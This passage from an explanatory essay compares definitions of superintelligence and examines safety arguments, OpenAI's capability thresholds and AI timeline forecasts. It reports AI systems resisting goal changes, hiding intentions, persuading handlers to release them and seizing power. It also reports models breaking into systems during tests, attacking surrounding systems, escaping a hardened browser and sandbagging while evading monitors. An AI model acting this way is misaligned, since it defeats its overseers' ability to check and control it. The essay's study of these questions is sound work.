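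The last obstacle is a deliberate slowdown after an accident or under public pressure, though competition between countries could override it. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much each of the seven obstacles matters. This seems right because each has a plausible remedy that nobody has tested at the necessary scale.

Google DeepMind's definition is also hard to test. Its researchers say people might not recognise an ASI if someone handed them one. A direct test would need thousands of experts and years of work, which they call completely impractical. OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar difficulty with AGI and tried to solve it with a financial measure. Google DeepMind's researchers kept their definition and listed the missing test as an open research problem.

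### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he considers imprecise and weighed down by science fiction and hype. He means a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. It would have no body but could control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

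Amodei used the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, where he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. A group like that, thinking at ten times human speed, would almost certainly outperform every existing organisation in a wide range of fields, which would make it a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Amodei therefore describes something close to superintelligence under a milder name, while Suleyman's April remark used the word "superintelligence" for something much more ordinary.

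The list is easier to check than a phrase like "greatly exceeds", because a system can meet some items and fail others. Its vaguest part is "most relevant fields". Amodei gives examples of these fields but doesn't name them all. "Relevant" seems to mean relevant to science and technology, so a system could qualify while being poor at diplomacy or bringing up children.

### A learner at Safe Superintelligence

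Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion, planned to build a superintelligence directly, without selling weaker systems first. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever in November 2025 if that was still the plan, he answered "maybe". Patel also asked how the company would make money, and Sutskever said it was concentrating on research and the answer would become clear later.

Sutskever thinks the term "AGI" has misled people. He says it caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else, and so came to mean a machine that can do everything. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, strengthened this idea because more pre-training made models better at almost everything at once. But he argues that a human being is not an AGI in that sense, since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need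 as they go.

Sutskever imagined building "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but is an excellent and eager student, then sending it out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He agreed when Dwarkesh Patel summarised this as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how.

Sutskever's superintelligent student is closer to the Legg-Hutter measure than Google DeepMind's definition of ASI is. Under the 2007 formula, an agent scores higher if it works out an unfamiliar environment quickly, and Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI should be compared with a learning method, not a finished model. But Sutskever didn't say how fast or how well his student would learn. Many bright teenagers could learn to be either a programmer or a doctor, so his definition needs those details to distinguish a superintelligent student from a bright one.

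Dwarkesh Patel suggested that copies of the student could learn thousands of jobs at once and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. The result would be a single model able to do every job in the economy, even without recursive self-improvement. Sutskever thought such a system could produce very rapid economic growth. He also said it would help to cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, though he was not sure how.

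He had come to favour releasing AI gradually, because people find powerful AI so hard to imagine that they need to see it. This gave him a reason to have products, but it didn't lead him to change his definition of superintelligence. The Decoder (2025) reported that he clarified his remarks a few days later, writing that existing methods would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

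### Alibaba's three stages

At Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu made ASI the Chinese technology company's ultimate goal. He called AGI a certainty but only a starting point, and expected ASI to improve itself and surpass people in every respect. Wu defined ASI by capability even though Alibaba had as much reason as Microsoft to tie the term to sales, since its cloud division rents computing power and AI models to businesses.

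Wu described three stages. In the first, AI learns from people by absorbing their written knowledge. In the second, which he thought the industry had reached, it assists people by using tools and acting in the real world. In the third, it surpasses people, which he thought would require direct access to raw data from the physical world and the ability to learn by itself. He said the goal of AGI was to free people from 80% of their daily work, while ASI would produce "super scientists" able to solve problems in medicine, materials and energy.

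In the same speech, Wu said that Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already promised for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. He expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. Alibaba's shares rose sharply that day. Superintelligence helped to justify the spending, as it had at Meta, and Wu's roadmap has no test for when the third stage begins. But he placed Alibaba's products in the second stage and didn't lower the standard for superintelligence to match them. A company can therefore use superintelligence to promote its business without redefining the term, and commercial pressure alone does not explain the change at Microsoft.

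### Do the systems of December 2026 qualify?

Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI is the hardest of these for current systems to meet, and Amodei's list is the easiest because it requires superiority only in most relevant fields.

Current systems already meet several items on Amodei's list. They can use a computer much as a remote worker does, and companies run enormous numbers of copies at once. They read and write far faster than people, though slow experiments and software can delay them.

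Their ability to work alone is close to what he described. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models could complete half of a set of harder new tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so by this measure models have reached "days" but not "weeks". The tasks also have answers that can be checked, and a 50% success rate would be poor for an employee. AI can already handle larger projects when the goals are well defined. Genewein and colleagues cite, for example, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

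The comparison with Nobel Prize winners is the uncertain criterion. Current systems meet it in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, had been unproven since 1859 until the proof from Anthropic. AI systems have also produced a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and constructed a solution to a version of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow that breaks down in finite time.

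The evidence for programming is nearly as strong. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, and in one project AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. This evidence falls a little short of Amodei's standard because METR compared models with skilled people rather than the best in the world.

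The other three fields Amodei named are biology, engineering and writing. AI systems propose new uses for existing drugs, but an experiment has to confirm each one, and nothing comparable to the Riemann proof has shown that they surpass the best biologists, engineers or novelists. If the five fields count equally, AI systems clearly pass in one, nearly pass in another and are unproven in three, which is not "most". Someone who counts mathematics, programming and the many sciences that depend on them could reasonably say that AI systems pass in most fields. Amodei's definition is the only one here that could be judged either met or unmet, depending on which fields count.

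Current systems fail the Google DeepMind test, although they can pass it on individual problems. The Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence of such a pass, because mathematicians did not prove it in the decade after 2010. The comparison is not exact, because nobody organised tens of thousands of mathematicians to work on it together, and a mathematician worked with Claude on the proof.

The test also requires reliability and success on virtually all tasks. A few famous proofs show what AI can achieve at its best, but they are little evidence of how often it fails. The imaginary experts could also spend their ten years reforming a school system, negotiating a treaty or developing a vaccine and testing it on patients. No AI system has outperformed a large organisation at anything like that. In the revised report, which refers to results as recent as November 2026, Genewein and colleagues still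 describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough", even for AGI.

Proving one theorem is weak evidence of how a model would do in a classroom, and the tests needed to measure breadth do not exist yet. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides thinking into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. It proposes giving AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same unpublished tests in each faculty. A system that scored below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary tasks, however well it did in the others. The paper finds large gaps in the existing benchmarks for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Problem solving,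 where AI is strongest, already has good benchmarks.

Their human sample would not be enough to identify a superintelligence anyway. They warn that even a 99th-percentile score in all ten faculties would need more scrutiny, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

Current models more clearly fall short of Sutskever's definition. A model's internal settings stop changing when training ends, so it does not learn a job over months as an apprentice does. It can consult notes and look things up, but Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning, very long tasks and reliable planning among the practical limits of current models. A future model that knew less than today's but kept learning would be closer to what Sutskever described.

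Current systems also do not meet Wu's definition, which requires surpassing people in every respect, because they are still weaker at some things. But his third stage may have begun in part, because AI systems already speed up AI research. Wang, at Meta, expected the ability behind the Riemann proof to automate much more of that research. If that happens, the narrow strengths of current systems could matter more than their gaps, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's graded scale would show the change earlier than a yes-or-no test of breadth.

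### The four questions

All these definitions measure ability, and none requires a system to have customers. They differ most in whom they compare it with.

| | Compared with | Fields | Margin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 2023, on ASI | Everyone | A wide range of non-physical tasks | None: "outperforms" | Ability, deployed or not |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026, on ASI | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Virtually all tasks | Reliably better and about ten times faster | Ability |
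| Universal AI | Every possible agent | All computable environments | The highest possible average | Ability to earn rewards |
| Amodei, 2024, on powerful AI | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields | "Smarter", and ten to a hundred times faster | Ability |
| Sutskever, 2025 | Nobody directly, though the model is a human student | Any job | Not stated | Ability to learn |
| Wu, 2025, on ASI | People, without saying which | Every respect | None: "surpass" | Ability, including self-improvement |

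## What safety researchers lose, and the replacement terms they propose

Safety researchers use "superintelligence" to argue that if a machine greatly outperforms people in nearly every field, people may be unable to correct it or shut it down. The argument depends on that level of ability, which is part of Bostrom's definition but not of one based on product value. Some researchers want to defend the older meaning, while others have proposed new terms, such as "overwhelming superintelligence" and "takeover-capable AI". The word may also be unnecessary, because AI companies' safety rules already name the specific abilities the companies consider dangerous.

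### From superhuman ability to loss of control

The standard argument goes like this:

1. A system greatly outperforms people at planning, persuasion, research and nearly all other mental work.
2. People therefore cannot reliably check what it is doing or stop it.
3. Its aims differ from theirs.
4. People therefore lose control of it.

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives an early version of the argument and keeps his 1998 definition almost unchanged. The abilities in that definition, such as scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills, are close to the research, planning and persuasion in the argument's opening premise, so any machine that meets the definition has the abilities the premise requires.

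Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might be able to defeat any attempt to interfere with its main goal by killing its opponents, blocking them or changing their minds. Even a system on an isolated computer that could communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to release it. His evidence was a 2002 role-play experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a person played the AI. The experiment suggests that one person can sometimes persuade another to agree to such a release, but it is weak evidence about machines.

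The premise about aims is a separate claim, since a very capable machine could also have the same goals as people. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could have almost any goal, from serving humanity to making as many paperclips as possible. He thought it would also resist attempts to change that goal, because a system built to make paperclips can work out that it will make fewer of them if its goal changes. By the same reasoning, a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, so he considered it very important to choose the right goal at the start.

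Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They define artificial superintelligence as AI that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task", according to a review in Lawfare. They also describe it as "smarter than humanity collectively", a much higher standard.

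In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why greater ability would not bring a machine's aims closer to ours. Two minds with the same information will make more similar predictions as they improve, because both check their predictions against the same reality, but no such check exists for their aims. This shows that good aims are not automatic, though it doesn't show that developers will fail to train them.

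Whether greater ability brings greater power is also open to dispute. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. An elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice, and Davis asked whether a superintelligent computer might have the same relation to people.

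Bostrom's book describes how a machine might turn ability into power. He lists six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has one of these only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. An AI with one superpower might use it to gain others. For example, a system that is very good at AI research might give itself social skills. In Bostrom's scenario the AI improves itself, hides its intentions while it prepares, and then acts openly. Every stage is conjecture, and Davis's doubt applies to each. But Davis's objection is mainly about whether people could stop such a machine, and they could find its work impossible to check even if it had little power.

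### The same argument with product value

If the argument began with "A system delivers product value for enterprises", the meaning Suleyman gave "superintelligence" at Microsoft in April 2026, the second step would no longer follow. A customer can check a transcription program against the recording and can stop it by cancelling the contract. If anything, businesses prefer to pay for software they can check and switch off.

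The claim about aims could still be true of some valuable systems, but loss of control would no longer follow from it. People can correct a program that pursues the wrong goal if they can see what it is doing and it cannot outmanoeuvre them. Without the argument's second step, that the system can outmanoeuvre people, a difference in aims is an ordinary product fault.

One of Bostrom's six superpowers, economic productivity, looks a little like product value. He included it because an AI could use the money it earned to take over the world. The income from Microsoft's transcription model goes to Microsoft, and the model does not use it.

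The danger would come from a system's ability to plan and persuade, and commercial value is rather poor evidence of that ability, because a company with many existing customers can earn a lot from an ordinary model. A defender of the April wording could reply that value and ability rise together. It is true that a system businesses trusted to run a whole division would have to plan and persuade very well, so its price would be a warning sign.

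People who accept the new definition will count harmless products as superintelligent, which makes warnings about superintelligence easier to dismiss. Suppose an office uses fifty programs that their sellers call superintelligent, and none has done anything worse than get a name wrong. If the manager hears that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the programs look like fifty counterexamples. They are not evidence about a machine that outthinks everyone, but the shared word makes them seem relevant.

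The opposite error is to leave out dangerous systems that nobody sells. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). None of these models is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but they show that a model can cause harm, or worry its makers, during training and testing, before a definition based on value to customers would apply.

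### Should researchers give up the word?

"Overwhelming Superintelligence", a post by Raymond Arnold, argues against using "superintelligence" without a qualifier. It appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. Arnold was concerned about a milder change in meaning than Microsoft's. He wrote that some people now use the word for systems that are "spikily good at some coding tasks" but don't generalise well or stay focused.

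Uneven systems of this kind do not surprise people who worry about AI. *The Problem*, a forum essay that makes much the same case as Yudkowsky and Soares, predicts that weak AIs will mix subhuman and superhuman skills, while strong ones will fall well outside the human range. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how to compare uneven minds in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*. If one sister composes better music and the other writes better novels, neither is clearly smarter, but it is silly to call them equals if one is better at two thousand things and the other at one. Current AI systems are among the hard cases between these two.

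Arnold thought that people need words for the systems in between, because most of the AIs they will want to discuss are "kinda general and kinda superintelligent and kinda aligned". He warned that anyone who insists "superintelligence" must always mean something overwhelmingly strong will have a lot of annoying conversations, even with other safety researchers. He advised people who want a term to keep a specific meaning to choose a clunky one that nobody wants to use casually, since the meaning of a simple word will keep drifting.

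He also had a reason unrelated to marketing, which was that the usual definition, a machine smarter than any human, covers some systems he thought people could probably build without disaster. He worried most about AI that was "overwhelmingly superhuman compared to humanity" or could quickly make itself so. Such a system could outthink all of humanity strategically, and any small flaw in its goals would have extreme results. He worried separately that large numbers of moderate superintelligences, each carefully controlled and very useful, might together gradually steer events to gain more power.

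Several readers defended the plain word "superintelligence". One asked why people were giving it up so quickly when Wikipedia and Google's AI-written summary both still gave the strong meaning. This reader had only very recently seen anyone use the word to mean doing better than most people at particular tasks, and asked whether a calculator or the chess computer Deep Blue would now count. Bostrom had already ruled out Deep Blue in 2003, adding that even at chess it was not vastly better than the best humans.

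Another reader thought it reasonable to want words for finer distinctions, but said people could add a stronger word, such as "hyperintelligence", and leave the old one alone. The same reader objected to changing the vocabulary to stay ahead of social media hype, because that would distort the language of people trying to think carefully. This reader admitted that a forum whose vocabulary differed too much from everyone else's might become inaccessible to outsiders, but did not want to abandon a word "at the slightest threatening gesture of the enemy".

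A third reader agreed with the defenders about history and with Arnold about what to do. The reader pointed out that Superman is far stronger than the strongest man, so the word suggests a different category of being. But "super" can also just mean "better", and marketing departments would take advantage of that.

The defenders are right about what "superintelligence" meant, but Arnold's forecast has held up better. Microsoft's April wording went further than the use he complained about, and a few forum members could not have prevented it. However, his replacement term, "overwhelming superintelligence", still contains the disputed noun, so someone who thinks superintelligence is business software will take it to mean very good business software. Companies can also easily put their own adjective in front of the noun, as Meta and Microsoft have done.

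### Terms for power

The discussion produced several other names, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| | Compared with | Fields | Margin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming superintelligence | All of humanity | Strategy above all | Orders of magnitude | Intelligence, and the power it brings |
| Galaxy-brained superintelligence | What people can foresee | Not stated | So large that nobody can say what it could do | Intelligence |
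| Takeover-capable AI | The world's defences | Whatever a takeover requires | Enough to succeed | Power |
| Independence-gaining AGI | The demands of surviving without people | Whatever survival requires | Enough to manage alone | Self-sufficiency |
| Out-of-control superintelligence | The people trying to control it | Not stated | None | Whether anyone controls it |

The reader who suggested "takeover-capable AI" liked that it describes the danger directly and does not imply a new category of intelligence. People who were smarter than their rivals only in limited ways have seized much of the world before. A machine could also do so through ordinary social dominance alone, by continually persuading others that they will do better if they obey.

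Whether an AI is "takeover-capable" depends on the world as well as on the AI's intelligence. Suppose a model could take over by exploiting flaws in the software that runs banks, power grids and armies. If engineers repaired those flaws, the same model might no longer be takeover-capable, although its intelligence had not changed. The same is true of "independence-gaining AGI". The reader who proposed that term imagined a system that earns money online and orders circuit boards by post, and noted that a system in control of a factory could become independent with less intelligence.

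One commenter objected that "overwhelming" doesn't belong in a description of how intelligent a system is, because whether AIs overwhelm people depends partly on how good the countermeasures are. The commenter preferred to reserve "galaxy-brained superintelligence" for machines so capable that controlling them is basically hopeless. Arnold thought it was useful to combine capability and countermeasures in one term, because people can avoid the bad outcome either by not building AI above a certain level of power or by making civilisation harder to overwhelm.

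Both have a point, but their terms serve different purposes. A term for power is better for judging how much danger the world is in this year, but it is harder to apply to a new model. A laboratory can test what the model does but not the defences of every country, and a court would have the same difficulty.

Terms for power, such as "takeover-capable AI", also cannot replace "superintelligence" in the argument about control. A takeover-capable AI could take over by definition, so the term doesn't help settle whether a much smarter machine would have that power. Davis and Bostrom disagreed about this question, and discussing it requires one word for the intelligence and another for the power that may follow from it.

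The discussion cleared up a confusion between an AI that nobody can control and an AI that could build one. People should handle the two differently, because in the second case they may still be able to stop the system from getting the computing power it would need to build it. The term "superintelligence" does not by itself separate the two, even in Bostrom's sense.

### Capability thresholds

Judging by the companies' safety frameworks, researchers could do without any of these terms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. One common element is a set of capability thresholds, levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new precautions. A company can follow such a policy without defining superintelligence. Microsoft has one, so Suleyman's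 remark in April did not by itself change which of its models need extra precautions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

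A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can invent a new attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the public test might be contaminated, so it built another from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. While taking the new test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a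 hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI reached this conclusion before it released Astra. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections, and it limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities at launch. The threshold therefore covered a system that had no customers, as a safety definition must. Astra isn't a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but no one had to decide that to apply the threshold.

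### What the thresholds leave out

The standard argument concerns planning, persuasion and research. OpenAI's framework has thresholds only for research, mostly AI research. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. So even this framework relies on a comparison with human ability in the part closest to Good's intelligence explosion.

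OpenAI also rated persuasion until April 2025, when its recent models had already reached the "medium" level, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. This reasoning suits political propaganda, which does its damage gradually and which OpenAI handles through its usage rules, but it applies less well to Bostrom's example of a machine that persuades its handlers to let it out, because one conversation could be enough.

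OpenAI puts long-term planning under long-range autonomy, a "research category" that it studies without setting High and Critical levels. Undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) are also research categories. These categories can still affect what OpenAI requires. For example, when a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked area, its safeguards must hold up against any ability it has to undermine them. But a model that was excellent at planning and deception would not cross a threshold if it was below High in all three tracked areas.

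In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI reads for signs of misbehaviour, and when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI has not found that Astra does this on its own. But the better a model becomes at hiding its behaviour, the less a clean test result proves. The standard argument depends on people losing the ability to check what a model is doing, which the cybersecurity threshold does not measure.

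OpenAI had also set the Critical threshold before it knew what to do when a model crossed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, pointed out this gap in the 2025 version. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the document before any model reached the threshold. On August 18, 2026, with Astra possibly at the threshold, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

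The company that builds a model also decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can change the requirements. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. To do so, it must judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit a race to lower standards, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

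A more basic problem with thresholds for separate fields is that they cover only dangers somebody has already thought of. A machine that outperformed people at nearly everything might find a route to power that no framework lists. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI has since called for successive thresholds of general capability that all developers would share, and suggested basing them on perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4.

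A general measure does not depend on a list of threats, so it could detect a broad increase in ability that no single field revealed. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts a body of text, and more tests would be needed to show how far the model exceeds people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable minds to agree in their predictions, but two models with the same score could have very different aims. OpenAI would partly address this by requiring developers to show that they can monitor a model before they go beyond the first threshold.

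The proposal depends on what "superintelligence" means as well as on the numbers. OpenAI wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", arguing that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. This is the standard argument, and it makes sense only if superintelligence means ability. Under the April meaning, OpenAI would be asking the industry to limit how useful its products become to businesses.

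## How the choice of definition changes the forecast

Published forecasts for very advanced AI range from the end of 2026 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but many are also predicting different events. In one survey, AI researchers' combined forecast for the automation of all human work moved by 69 years when the wording changed from "tasks" to "occupations". Altman and Suleyman have both described superintelligence as close, using vague definitions. AI models already meet Suleyman's April 2026 definition because they deliver product value to businesses, so it leaves no future date to forecast.

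### Tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before. Most respondents answered only some of the questions. None of the questions behind the figures below used the word "superintelligence".

The survey team asked 1,714 of the researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The team asked 774 researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The team told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it,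 and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better than people could do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had produced the same pattern.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two forecasts differ by 69 years, but they offer several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Some may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or estimated when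 automation would be adopted despite being told to estimate when it would be feasible. Disruption seems unlikely to explain much of the gap, because respondents would have to consider a breakdown of science very probable. Thinking about particular jobs is a more believable cause, since it is easy to agree in the abstract that machines could do "every task", but the team did not test either explanation.

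The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years in which they thought the chance of achieving a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of achieving it within a fixed number of years. For the milestone about tasks, the date for a 50% chance was 2040 (17 years away) in the first format and 2057 (34 years away) in the second, though the definition was the same.

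*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap between tasks and occupations was already in the survey answers before anyone fitted curves to them. Asked about the situation in twenty years, the median researcher gave machines a 30% chance of doing every task and a 2% chance of doing every occupation. Adamczewski also found that the press and other writers had reported the 2047 forecast for tasks far more widely than the 2116 forecast for occupations, so most readers saw only the earlier date.

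### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). In April and May 2026 the institute asked them about AGI, which it defines as a commercially available AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

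The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, but both dates are conditional. The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such an AI existed, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. It then asked for a date assuming that this happened. The experts' 2050 therefore corresponds to an overall chance of about 40%, half of 80%. The experts put 75% of the conditional chance before 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. By this rough calculation, which combines the medians of separate answers, a headline that gave 2050 as the experts' even-odds date would be about seven years too early.

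A footnote in the same article describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is much harder than outperforming someone at the 90th percentile. The article therefore contains both the institute's careful definition and a stricter one, and anyone who quotes 2050 has to decide which one the date refers to.

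The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, proposes a threshold for superintelligence in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). An AI counts as artificial superintelligence if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

This definition puts a number on Bostrom's "greatly" by requiring a superintelligence to lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median. If the median mathematician scores 100 on a test and the best scores 150, a superintelligence would have to score 250. Anyone who applies the definition to real work has to choose whether to measure leads as differences or ratios. If the best programmer gets ten times as much done as the median one, a superintelligence would need 28 times the median output when leads are differences, and 1,000 times when they are ratios.

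The group has largely dropped "AGI" in favour of narrower milestones, although it still uses the term loosely for all of them. One milestone is an Automated Coder, which can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Another is a "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives two of the group's forecasters' median dates for an expert-dominating AI, December 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Eli Lifland.

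By August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a write-up of an interview with him. He also thought superintelligence was probably only a few years away. Some of the apparently large revision from 2030 to 2028 may come from the change of milestone alone, because AI research is one field and an expert-dominating AI must be excellent in nearly all of them. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes its dates as only slightly earlier than before. There, a third forecaster gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

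All the dates in the update assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The forecasters admitted that they had not thought much about this assumption before, and that some of them had been making it while their published notes implied the opposite. Two of their earlier dates could therefore differ because the forecasters disagreed about technology or about politics.

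In 2026, Sentinel, a forecasting group that publishes a regular bulletin, asked its forecasters when an AI would be "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", assuming no slowdowns or catastrophes. It reported five median dates: 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The forecasters were up to twenty years apart despite having the same wording and condition, so a shared definition does not remove disagreement, though it makes it more likely that people are disagreeing about the same thing.

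### A question with a referee

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, sets rules for deciding when the event in each question has happened. One of its longest-running questions, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single software system to meet several criteria, all of which at least some people can meet. One criterion is passing a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person. The participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. Manifold, a prediction market, has a copy of the question with the same rules.

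In August 2025, the median forecast of 1,741 people on the stricter question was July 2032, and the middle half of forecasts ran from November 2027 to December 2041. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a looser question opened on the same site seven months before the stricter one, had a median of October 2027 when a similar number of people had forecast on it. The easier criteria for a "weakly general" system moved the median nearly five years earlier.

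Exact rules can still describe the wrong thing. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that its creator would not feel comfortable calling the first system to satisfy the Metaculus rules AGI. Only a handful of people had traded on it, so the percentage means little. But the creator's worry is reasonable, because a rigid model that could not develop new abilities for itself might still pass.

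### The executives' dates

Executives of AI companies usually give earlier dates than the survey researchers and panels, and they rarely say exactly what they are predicting.

| | Date | Predicted event | What the reported remark leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2025 | "Another couple of years" | AI plausibly makes scientific discoveries that people cannot make on their own | How many discoveries, and in which fields |
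| Altman, September 2025 | By 2030 | Models do things that people cannot | Which things |
| Altman, February 2026 | End of 2028 | Data centres may hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do | How to measure and add up capacity |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | 12 to 18 months | AI reaches human level on most professional tasks | Which professionals |
| Suleyman, June 2026 | "Just around the corner" | Superintelligence: AI matches people on all tasks and dramatically exceeds them on many | The year, and how much is "dramatically" |
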